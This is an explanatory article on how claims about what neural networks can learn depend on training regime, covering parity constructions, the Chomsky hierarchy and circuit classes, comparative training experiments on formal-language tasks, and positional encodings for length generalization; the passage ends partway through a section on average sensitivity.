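# How far claims about what neural networks can learn depend on training data, curriculum and scale

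## What does it mean to say that a neural network can do something?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. People choose the program's general design, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the program does well on a set of examples. Researchers publish many capacity claims, which are statements about what a given design can or cannot do, such as that it can add long numbers or cannot keep track of nested brackets. Some capacity claims rest on mathematical proof. Many others rest on training a network and testing it, and the result may change with the examples, their order, the size of the network, or even the weights' random starting values. A failed test may therefore reflect a limit of the design, or only the training that one team gave it. Much of the disagreement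 over what networks can learn arises because people mean different things by "can".

### From a design to a trained model

A network's architecture specifies which units it contains and how they connect, but not the values of its weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Units between the input and the output form hidden layers.

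In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through the layers once. A recurrent network, or RNN, processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in the state. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, processes all positions of a text in parallel. It mixes information between positions by attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the text.

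Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and the optimizer is the exact rule for turning gradients into steps. The starting weights are random, and the seed is the number that determines the random draws. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in the 1985 report that helped popularize this method, explained that hidden units starting with equal weights receive identical error signals, so they change identically and can never learn to do different jobs. Random starting weights prevent this.

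Large language models are trained in several stages. Pretraining is the long, general first stage, in which the model usually learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The network produces its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. Each later stage starts with the weights from the previous one.

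### Training as a function

All of this fits on one line. Let $A$ be an architecture, and let $r$ be the training regime, meaning everything else that determines the final weights $w$:

$$w = \mathrm{Train}(A, r), \qquad r = (\text{data, order, loss, optimizer, size, length, seed})$$

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a function that takes in a setup and returns a trained model. It then differentiates a measurement of that model, such as the loss on held-out data, with respect to the setup. The derivative gives the change in the measurement if, for example, one training example counted slightly more. The method repeatedly reruns parts of training and must reach the same weights each time, which it does as long as the order of the data and every other source of randomness are fixed. In one application, tampering with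 an image classifier's training data lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, from 92% to 78%.

"Can" may refer to three different things. An architecture has the expressive capacity for a task if some setting of its weights would do the task, whether or not any training would find that setting. The output of $\mathrm{Train}(A, r)$ has the learned capacity for the task if this course of training did arrive at such weights. Performance is how the trained model does on a particular test, under the conditions of that test.

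Performance can understate learned capacity, as when a badly worded prompt keeps a language model from showing a skill it has. It can also overstate learned capacity, because a network whose rule works only on short inputs will pass a test that contains only short inputs. Expressive and learned capacity coincide in one classic case, a single threshold unit with no hidden layer. The perceptron learning rule finds suitable weights for such a unit whenever they exist, but this guarantee does not extend to networks with hidden layers.

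### Four readings of one sentence

Write $f_w$ for the function that the network computes with weights $w$. The sentence "architecture $A$ can do task $T$" then has at least four readings:

1. *Some weights*: there is a $w$ for which $f_w$ does $T$.
2. *Some regime*: there is an $r$ for which the network with weights $\mathrm{Train}(A, r)$ does $T$.
3. *This regime*: the network does $T$ after training under the particular $r$ that somebody ran.
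4. *Most ordinary regimes*: the network does $T$ after training under most of the regimes that a competent practitioner would try.

One successful run establishes the "this regime" reading, which implies the "some regime" and "some weights" readings. The reverse implications do not hold. The readings also cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest, because success under one lucky regime does not show that most regimes succeed, and a network that succeeds under most regimes may still fail under the one in question.

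The order is reversed for claims that a network cannot do something. A proof that no weights perform the task rules out success under every training regime. A failed training run shows only that the network did not learn the task under that regime, yet published claims that "transformers cannot do $T$" are often based only on such runs.

Each kind of claim also needs different evidence. A mathematician can show that some weights work by writing them down, without training anything. One successful run shows that some training regime works, but no number of failed runs can show that none does, because there are always more regimes to try. A claim about most ordinary regimes needs runs across a stated range of regimes, because what counts as ordinary is a judgment.

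The "some regime" reading also has to require that the starting weights be random in the usual way. If a regime could include any starting weights, one could start at the solution and train for zero steps, and "some regime" would mean the same as "some weights".

Readers can easily miss how experimenters score repeated runs. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, with ten seeds for each configuration, and reported the best of the ten scores as their main result. They reasoned that the maximum better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. That is sound if the claim is that a network can learn a task under some regime. Readers who want to know how a typical run performs need the means and variances, which are in an appendix.

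### A worked example: parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. Rumelhart and colleagues called parity a very difficult problem because the most similar inputs, those that differ in a single bit, need opposite answers, but a small network can compute it exactly.

Take $n$ input bits and $n$ threshold units, and connect every input to every unit with weight 1. Set the thresholds so that unit $k$ fires if at least $k$ of the inputs are 1. Call the outputs of these units $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and combine them with alternating signs:

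$$\text{output} = h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - h_4 + \dots$$

For four bits there are sixteen possible inputs, but each unit responds only to the number of 1s, so five cases cover them all.

| Number of 1s | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

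*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives the general proof in an appendix, and it is just as short. If $s$ inputs are 1, the first $s$ units output 1 and the rest output 0. The network's output is then an alternating sum of $s$ terms, $1 - 1 + 1 - \dots$, which equals 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even.

ReLU units can also compute parity. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units is enough for $n$-bit parity. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) gives explicit weights of modest size that compute the parity of any chosen subset of $k$ bits with $k+1$ units, though the paper is about how hard the same function is to learn.

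The construction establishes only the "some weights" claim, because it involves no data, loss or optimizer. Gradient descent could not train the network in the table as it stands, because a threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope to follow. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve for this reason.

With smooth units, they trained a four-bit network to compute parity, using 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns and a learning rate of 0.5. In the learned solution, the number of active hidden units equals the number of 0s in the input, which is roughly a mirror image of the solution above. So the "some regime" claim is also true for four bits. However, the network saw every input during training, so the run is no evidence about generalization.

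Two-bit parity, better known as exclusive-or (XOR), illustrates the remaining readings. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on it hundreds of times and report only two failures. Both networks had two hidden units and ended at the same local minimum, a setting of the weights where any small change increases the loss. One was still stuck after 6,587 presentations of each pattern at a learning rate of 0.25. They note that the network escapes at a learning rate of 0.5 or above. In this case, the same architecture and data lead to failure or success depending on the learning rate, a single number in the training regime.

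Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, varied the regime more widely, using up to 32 hidden units and learning rates from 0.1 to 0.75. Networks learned XOR across that range, in about 68 to 450 presentations, but became unstable at higher learning rates. This is the kind of evidence needed to claim that networks can learn something in "most ordinary regimes", and it is quite good for a two-bit problem.

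Results differ for long strings. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on random strings of 20 to 300 bits and found that they "appear unable to learn" parity unless the input also contains pause tokens, meaningless filler symbols that give the network extra positions to compute in. The caution in "appear" is warranted because the runs carefully tested one training regime and don't rule out success in others. They used 500,000 training strings for each length, 50 passes through the data, one optimizer at one learning rate, and three seeds. Gradient training is known to have difficulty with long parities, but the difficulty is in finding the right weights, so it doesn't affect the table above.

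### Ranking tasks by difficulty

To say that one architecture can do more than another, researchers need an independent scale of difficulty. They mostly borrow one of two scales from theoretical computer science. Both treat a task as a language, which is a set of strings. A network does the task if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The strings can be any length. A fixed maximum length would make every language finite, and many of the distinctions would disappear, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*

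The Chomsky hierarchy, which dates from 1956, sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Context-free languages, such as the set of palindromes, need a stack, a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. Context-sensitive languages, such as the set of words written twice in a row, need a tape of bounded length on which every entry is accessible. Languages that need a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape, are at the top. Counter languages, which a finite automaton with one or more integer counters can recognise, fall partway up the hierarchy.

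The other scale uses circuits, which are networks of logic gates. AC⁰ contains the tasks that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do. A gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) argues that circuits suit transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy does because a transformer, like a circuit, computes in parallel through a fixed number of layers, whereas an automaton moves through a string step by step.

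The two scales disagree about what is hard, as a few standard tasks show:

| Task | Machine that suffices | Place among circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Finite automaton with two states | Outside AC⁰, inside TC⁰ |
| Majority: are more than half the bits 1? | Automaton with a counter | Outside AC⁰, inside TC⁰ |
| Balanced brackets, one type | Automaton with a counter | Outside AC⁰, inside TC⁰ |
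| Balanced brackets, several types | Automaton with a stack | Outside AC⁰, inside TC⁰ |
| Composing shuffles of five objects | Finite automaton | Probably outside TC⁰ |

Parity is at the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, since an automaton with two states can compute it by switching state at every 1. But circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth $d$ need a number of gates that grows like $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$, up to a constant in the exponent, to compute the parity of $n$ bits, while $n + 1$ threshold gates are enough at depth two. Dyck languages, the languages of balanced brackets, matter because every context-free language can be derived from one by intersecting it with a regular language and translating the result symbol by symbol. Ackerman and Cybenko (2020) cite this theorem, due to Chomsky and Schützenberger, in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*.

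Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main bounds for transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps. If the number of bits of precision stays constant as inputs grow, such transformers recognise only languages in AC⁰. If it grows with the logarithm of the input length, they recognise only languages in TC⁰. These bounds hold for the idealised transformers in each theorem whatever their weights, so no training regime can get around them.

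Parity again shows how much the idealisation matters. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with ordinary attention cannot compute it, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed transformers that do. Strobl and colleagues explain that both results are correct. Hahn assumed that the functions inside the network change smoothly with their input and that its predictions become near-perfect as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak's two constructions each drop one of those assumptions.

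### What Turing-completeness proofs assume

The strongest capacity claims state that an architecture is Turing-complete, meaning that with suitable weights it can compute anything that any computer can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this for recurrent networks in the early 1990s. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) points out that the proof assumes unlimited computation time after the network has read the input, and a state that holds numbers of infinite precision. It needs infinite precision because it stores a whole stack in a single number $g$. To push a 0 onto the stack, the network replaces $g$ by $g/4 + 1/4$. In the 32-bit arithmetic of ordinary hardware, roughly 15 pushes use up the available digits. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple RNNs with finite precision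 and one step per input symbol recognise exactly the regular languages. The assumptions about precision and time therefore determine whether the architecture is at the top or the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy. Weiss and colleagues add that training by gradients is unlikely to find solutions as carefully arranged as the stack encoding.

Transformers get the extra time from chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers. With unlimited steps, transformers are Turing-complete. The early proofs of this replaced ordinary softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position, with "hard" attention, which puts weight only on the highest-scoring ones. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention.

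They also moved from "some weights" towards "some regime". With an idealised learner, their transformers are guaranteed to achieve length generalization, which means succeeding on inputs longer than any in training. This learner fits all inputs up to some length and favours small, simple transformers among those that fit. Once that length is large enough, the transformer it selects is correct on inputs of every length. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to behave like this learner.

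The newest constructions replace one idealisation with another. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that the construction in Jiang and colleagues' proof needs exponentially many steps to simulate a Turing machine, and precision that grows in proportion to the machine's running time. Their own construction works at realistic precision and takes about as many steps as the machine. However, its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the running time, so a suitable transformer exists for any given time limit, but no single one works for all of them.

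In one study, researchers trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search procedure, and the models failed once the chain of thought grew too long. A larger model fixed this, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic hardly helped, as their theory would suggest. The researchers acknowledge that although the same methods give a transformer for every regular language up to any chosen length, transformers are still hard to train on such tasks.

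## How well do formal hierarchies predict what trained networks learn?

A proof can place an architecture on the Chomsky hierarchy or among circuit classes, but finding out which tasks a network will learn in practice requires training networks and comparing them. Delétang and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2022. Later studies have reused their tasks, changed their method and overturned some of their results.

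### Placing trained networks on the Chomsky hierarchy

The 15 tasks come from three levels of the hierarchy. The regular tasks include Parity and Even Pairs, in which the network must decide whether the first and last symbols of a string are equal. Reversing a string is context-free. Duplicating a string, adding binary numbers and sorting are context-sensitive. Each model trained on freshly drawn strings of at most 40 symbols, usually for a million steps, and was then tested on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The score was the share of output symbols that the network got right, averaged over the unseen lengths, and 90% counted as solving the task.

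Besides a plain RNN, an LSTM and a transformer, the team trained two RNNs with extra memory. The Stack-RNN can push symbols onto a stack and pop them off, and the Tape-RNN can write on a tape and move along it. Judged by their best runs, the recurrent networks matched the hierarchy fairly well. The plain RNN solved only the four regular tasks. The Stack-RNN also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and the Tape-RNN solved all of these plus four of the seven context-sensitive tasks. The LSTM solved the regular tasks and Bucket Sort, a context-sensitive task that needs only counters. The transformer did not match any level of the hierarchy. It solved Even Pairs and Bucket Sort but scored 52% on Parity, a regular task where guessing gives 50%.

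Some trained networks seem to learn real algorithms. A Stack-RNN trained to reverse strings pushes every symbol onto its stack until the input ends, then pops them off one by one. The same network failed when its training strings had fewer than ten symbols, so its success depended on the training data.

The choice to report the best of ten seeds matters a great deal here, as the averages show:

| Network and task | Best run (%) | Mean (%) |
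|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Even Pairs | 96.4 | 67.7 |
| Transformer, Bucket Sort | 91.9 | 35.7 |
| LSTM, Bucket Sort | 99.3 | 79.4 |
| Stack-RNN, Modular Arithmetic with brackets | 96.1 | 75.8 |
| Tape-RNN, Binary Addition | 100.0 | 74.3 |
| Tape-RNN, Missing Duplicate | 100.0 | 66.1 |

If the 90% threshold applied to mean scores, the transformer would solve no tasks, and the Tape-RNN would solve only two above the regular level. The Tape-RNN would still lead on the context-sensitive tasks, but by a smaller margin. The published placement therefore reflects what each network learns in its best runs.

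A maximum score also depends on the number of runs, and more runs can only raise it, which favours the Tape-RNN. The plain RNN had 30 runs per task (ten seeds at three learning rates), the transformer had 150 because the team tried five ways of marking positions, and the Tape-RNN had 180. The effect is probably small, since the plain RNN's scores on most of the context-sensitive tasks varied little between seeds.

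The team notes that a failure on a task shows only that their training did not find weights that solve it, not that no such weights exist. In their discussion they go further and suggest that there may be hard limits to what scaling can achieve, because more data and more layers did not help the transformer solve tasks at higher levels of the hierarchy.

### Networks as true recognizers

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, called recognizers. Delétang's networks instead computed an output string from an input string, although for about half the tasks the output was a single symbol. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that such experiments concern a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. They trained RNNs, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings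 from 18 languages, most of them counterparts of Delétang's 2022 tasks.

A recognizer needs negative examples, but a random string is usually too easy to reject, so half the time the team made a negative example by applying a few random edits to a valid string. Training strings again had up to 40 symbols and test strings up to 500. The team gave every network two scores, the mean over ten runs and the best of 40 runs. For the second score, they used validation strings of up to 80 symbols to help pick out the models that generalize. They call this score "expressivity", although it comes from trained networks and so measures what they learned.

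The RNN and LSTM beat the transformer on most languages. On Parity, both recurrent networks reached 100% in their best runs and the transformer reached 60%. No network scored 100% on any language above the regular level except Majority. High scores below 100% can be misleading. The RNN and LSTM scored 92% on Binary Addition, but every string they misjudged had the right format and the wrong sum, and those are the strings that test addition.

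Some of the 2022 findings were reversed. On Even Pairs, Delétang's RNN and LSTM had scored perfectly and the transformer had averaged 68%. In the new experiments, the transformer averaged 99%, the LSTM 83% and the RNN 60%. Recognition alone may not explain this, because Butoi and colleagues also used more layers, dropout (random silencing of units during training) and a different transformer. But the reversal shows that the ranking of architectures can depend on the set-up, even on a task as simple as comparing two symbols.

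A yes-or-no label gives a network little to learn from, so the team also tried two auxiliary objectives: predicting the next symbol of a valid string, and listing every symbol that could legally come next. Listing the legal symbols was crucial for the RNN on Even Pairs, while predicting the next symbol lowered the LSTM's accuracy on Parity. Neither objective helped everywhere, and training on the yes-or-no label alone most often worked best.

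### Seven theories, 19 tasks

By 2026 theorists were using several rivals to the Chomsky hierarchy to predict what transformers can do, and their predictions conflicted. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out which tasks seven of these theories classify as "easy" or "hard" for transformers, proving the missing cases themselves. They then ran experiments to test the predictions.

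Their 19 tasks include Majority, Parity, binary addition, and balanced brackets with limited or unlimited nesting. In Index, the network returns the symbol at a given position, and in Edge Existence it determines whether a list of a graph's edges contains a particular edge. In 1-hop induction, it finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returns the symbol that followed it. With two or three hops, it repeats the lookup, each time starting from the position of the symbol it just found.

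Each task has a size $n$, such as the number of bits, and the team ran three experiments:

- *Learning in distribution.* A four-layer transformer trained and was tested on inputs of the same size, from 8 up to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five seeds. A task counted as easy if any run succeeded at size 256.
- *Length generalization.* Transformers trained on sizes 8 to 32 and faced sizes up to 256. The team tried 27 configurations (three model sizes and nine ways of marking positions), again with five seeds. A task counted as easy if one trained model succeeded at every size.
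- *Pretrained language models.* Five models, among them GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered from a description and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if any one of them succeeded at size 128.

Success meant a normalized accuracy of at least 90%. If $a$ is the accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of the best constant answer, the normalized accuracy is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

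On Parity, where $b$ is one half, a network therefore has to get 95% of the answers right. For bracket and addition tasks, the team used plain accuracy, and every part of the answer had to be correct.

The table gives the number of correct predictions for each theory. Not every experiment includes every task, and the sensitivity theory covers only functions of bits. The last row is a baseline computed from the same results.

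| Theory | A task is "easy" if ... | In distribution | Length generalization | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | a finite automaton can do it without counting in cycles | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | shallow AND, OR and NOT circuits can do it | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | such circuits can do it with majority gates added | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | a program can do it by counting earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
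| MPC | many small computers can do it in a fixed number of message rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | a fixed amount of information about the earlier input is enough | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | few single-bit changes alter the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| *No theory* | *never: always answer "hard"* | *11 of 19* | *10 of 16* | *15 of 17* |

Of the six theories that cover every task, C-RASP did best, and it was the only one to beat the baseline for length generalization. For language models, none of the theories beat the baseline. TC⁰ and MPC, under which 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy, did worse than the baseline in all three experiments.

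The mistakes follow from what each theory leaves out. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO assume hard attention, which cannot average over a whole input, so they classify Majority as hard. Yet small transformers learned it and generalized to inputs eight times longer than any in training. C-RASP instead models attention as a plain average over earlier positions and cannot look up a symbol by its content, so it classifies 1-hop induction as hard. Trained transformers learned that task too, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalized to the longest inputs. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that, for a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter $m$, every C-RASP program needs a length of at least order $2^m/m$, while a single softmax attention head needs a width of only order $m$.

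Some theory supports C-RASP's success at predicting length generalization. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) connected variants of C-RASP to length generalization, and its results suggest that transformers generalize on a smaller set of tasks than TC⁰. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes tasks that are all in TC⁰ but on which length generalization varies a lot, in line with C-RASP. Real training stops at one length, however, and the proofs are about an idealized learner. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) explains, they treat training as a sequence of transformers, fitted to longer and longer inputs, that settles on a single algorithm.

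A theory can predict much better on a narrower set of tasks. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, worked out exactly which languages a transformer can recognize if it has fixed precision, soft attention and no view of later symbols. They then trained transformers on languages inside and outside this class. The transformers generalized perfectly over length on languages in the class and consistently failed to do so on the others. This is among the most accurate predictions in the field, though it covers only formal languages, not the lookup and graph tasks on which other theories failed.

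### Why "hard" was the safer prediction

Adding up the cells in Altabaa and colleagues' results gives 34 correct "hard" predictions out of 40 in distribution, and 47 correct "easy" predictions out of 83. For length generalization, 27 of 34 "hard" predictions and 33 of 68 "easy" ones were correct. For language models, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions and 11 of 69 "easy" ones were correct.

Part of this gap reflects the base rate. Most of the tasks turned out to be hard, so a prediction of "hard" was more likely to be right. In the language-model experiment, 15 of 17 tasks were hard (88%), so a success rate of 38 in 40 (95%) is not very impressive. In distribution, however, only 11 of 19 tasks were hard (58%) and the "hard" predictions were right 85% of the time, so the theories did contribute something.

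The rest of the gap arises because the formal results don't show that training will find a solution. A prediction that a task is "easy" usually rests on weights that somebody constructed by hand, and gradient descent may never find them. Membership in TC⁰ is even weaker evidence. TC⁰ is an upper bound on what transformers can compute, so placing a task within it shows only that the bound doesn't rule the task out. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that even a short program need not be easy to learn. A small transformer might find one by chance, but a large one with random starting weights mixes many computations together chaotically.

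A correct "hard" prediction may still be right for the wrong reason. Parity counts as hard under star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP because they cannot express it. But in the experiment, the transformers could not even fit their training data. On eight-bit strings, training accuracy was between 50% and 59% with 65,536 examples, although only 256 different strings exist. A transformer of fixed size can represent a function of eight bits, so the obstacle must have been training, which the sensitivity theory addresses.

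The grades also depend on how much training the team did. Each in-distribution run took 2,048 steps, compared with a million in the 2022 study. Accuracy on binary addition was still improving with more data, and tasks that combine Index with AND or OR also looked learnable with more examples, so a few "hard" grades might change with more training. The "easy" grades, however, are generous. Brackets of one type with unlimited nesting count as easy for length generalization because one run in 135 succeeded.

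### Where small transformers and language models part ways

Altabaa and colleagues found some tasks that a small transformer could do but a large language model could not, and others that only the large language model could do.

Small transformers learned Majority and Index at every size. The language models managed both only on short inputs, and none reached the 90% threshold at size 128. Their failure on Majority cannot be a limit of transformers in general, since the small ones learned it. The team suggests possible causes, including tokenization, the data, and the effects of training on many tasks at once, but did not test these separately.

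On Edge Existence, the language models passed and the small transformers failed. The team then put the question before the list of edges, so that the network could use it while processing each edge, and labelled every edge as a match or not, instead of labelling only the final answer. The same architecture then solved the task at every size except 128, where its best run reached 87%. One configuration trained on small graphs generalized to 256 nodes. These results show that the small transformers had originally failed to learn a task that their architecture could represent. Because the team made both changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered more.

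Reasoning changed the language-model results more than anything else. When GPT-5 could write out intermediate steps, it solved most of the task settings up to size 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and one version of Index that combines three lookups. The team suspects that the format of the bracket questions caused the bracket failures. On addition, between 3% and 25% of the answers ran out of tokens, though excluding them would not change the grade. These results don't contradict the seven theories, which cover a single pass through the network, but they mean that a correct "hard" prediction about a language model may be a poor guide to how the model performs in ordinary use.

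### How positions decide length generalization

Attention by itself ignores the order of symbols, so most transformers add a positional encoding, which indicates where each symbol is. An absolute encoding marks each symbol with its place in the sequence. A relative encoding adjusts attention according to the distance between two symbols. RoPE, which many language models use, does this by rotating vectors. Some transformers use no encoding (NoPE) and rely on the fact that no position can attend to later ones.

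Positional encodings offer a simple explanation for the transformer's poor results in 2022. A network trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols was not trained on position 41. Delétang and colleagues found that a transformer's internal activations at length 150 looked nothing like those at length 40, and they suspected that the positional encodings were the cause.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on the same 15 tasks in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. They drew random numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them, and used them as positions instead of numbering the symbols 1, 2, 3 and so on. A string of five symbols might get the positions 12, 340, 751, 1,208 and 1,990. These positions still show the order of the symbols, and over many training steps the network is trained on positions far beyond 40, even though the strings stay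 short.

With a randomized relative encoding, the transformer's score rose from 58% to 95% on Reverse String and from 54% to 100% on Missing Duplicate, a context-sensitive task in which the network must identify a hidden symbol in a string that consists of the same word twice. The transformer now solved four tasks instead of two. It still failed on modular arithmetic and on Parity, where it scored about 52%, and its score on Binary Addition rose only to 64%.

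Unseen positions are therefore one of several causes of failure. An earlier study, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), shifted all positions by a random amount during training, which also covers every position in the test. Length generalization improved but remained imperfect. Ruoss and colleagues say another likely cause is that attention becomes less focused as inputs grow. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) later replaced the random whole numbers with random continuous values and reported better results on longer inputs.

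For addition, it took a change in how the data are written. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers to add decimal numbers of up to 40 digits, and their best model scored above 98% on numbers of 100 digits. Their recipe had four ingredients:

- The digits run backwards, so that the model can work out each digit from the two digits above it and the last carry.
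- Every digit has an index hint, a letter that marks its place. The sum 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (before reversal).
- The positions are random, as in the work of Ruoss and colleagues.
- The encoding is FIRE, which adds a learned bias to the attention between positions $i$ and $j$.

The FIRE bias is

$$f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x)=\log(cx+1),$$

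where the function $f$ and the numbers $c$ and $L$ are learned. The distance $i-j$ can never be larger than $i$, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the input gets. The network never has to deal with a value outside the range it knows.

Without index hints, none of the encodings generalized to longer sums. The hints address the main difficulty, finding which two digits to add together. Models without them often added a neighbouring digit by mistake. The hints arguably solve part of the problem for the model and so change the task, but the model still has to learn to use them at lengths it has never seen.

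The ingredients also interact. Random positions helped FIRE but hurt another relative encoding, KerpleLog, while random spaces between the digits hurt FIRE and helped KerpleLog. The best encoding therefore depends on the data format. Altabaa and colleagues found that which encodings generalized also depended on the task. Sinusoidal encodings, a standard absolute type, generalized on a version of Index, relative ones on 1-hop induction, and only NoPE on one-type brackets with unlimited nesting.

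Theory does not yet account for how positional encodings affect length generalization. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that learned absolute encodings are undefined beyond the training length, and that RoPE is hard to capture in a theory of length generalization, even though it may be what impairs generalization in practice.

The successes also depend on the starting weights. Zhou and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. All ten reached a training loss near zero and were perfect on sums of the lengths they had seen. Their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, and the 98% comes from the best of the ten.

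### What is left of the 2022 placing

The claim that transformers in general fail above the regular level is wrong. Reversing a string is context-free and finding a missing duplicate is context-sensitive, and transformers learned both once their positions were randomized. The warning about scaling also looks weaker. The 2022 team varied the amount of training and the number of layers, but neither change would have given the network the positions above 40 that it lacked on these two tasks.

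The observation that transformers do not fit the Chomsky hierarchy has held up better. If anything, Ruoss and colleagues strengthened it, because their transformer solved two context-sensitive tasks but failed on Parity, a regular task.

Even on parity, transformers do not always fail. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The paper uses this idea to redesign the training and obtains strong length generalization on both parity and addition. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also reports better length generalization on parity, using a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly and takes more passes on harder inputs. Because its depth is no longer fixed, this network is arguably a different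 architecture.

The 2022 ranking of recurrent networks has been challenged less. Butoi and colleagues agree that plain RNNs and LSTMs rarely get past the regular level, but they did not test networks with a stack or a tape. The evidence for the top of the ranking therefore still comes largely from the best runs of the original experiment.

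## Why does training miss solutions that a network can represent?

Eight-bit parity, which the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues could not fit, is one case of training missing an available solution. This can happen in three ways:

- *Failure to fit.* The network never does well on its training examples.
- *Failure to generalize.* The network does well on its training examples but follows a rule that goes wrong on other inputs.
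- *Failure of the objective.* The loss rates a wrong network as highly as the right one, or higher, so even a perfect search for the lowest loss could end at the wrong network.

Parity is the best-studied task that networks fail to fit, and theorists explain the failure in two ways. One explanation applies only to transformers and is based on how strongly the answer depends on single bits. The other applies to every architecture trained with gradients, but only when the network has to discover which bits determine the answer.

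### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of bits whose flipping would change the answer. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of length $n$, which is also the expected number for a random input:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped.

With three bits, flipping any one bit changes the parity, so all eight strings have sensitivity 3 and the average is 3. For majority, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes the majority. The other six strings have sensitivity 2. In 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. The average is $(2 \cdot 0 + 6 \cdot 2)/8 = 1.5$.

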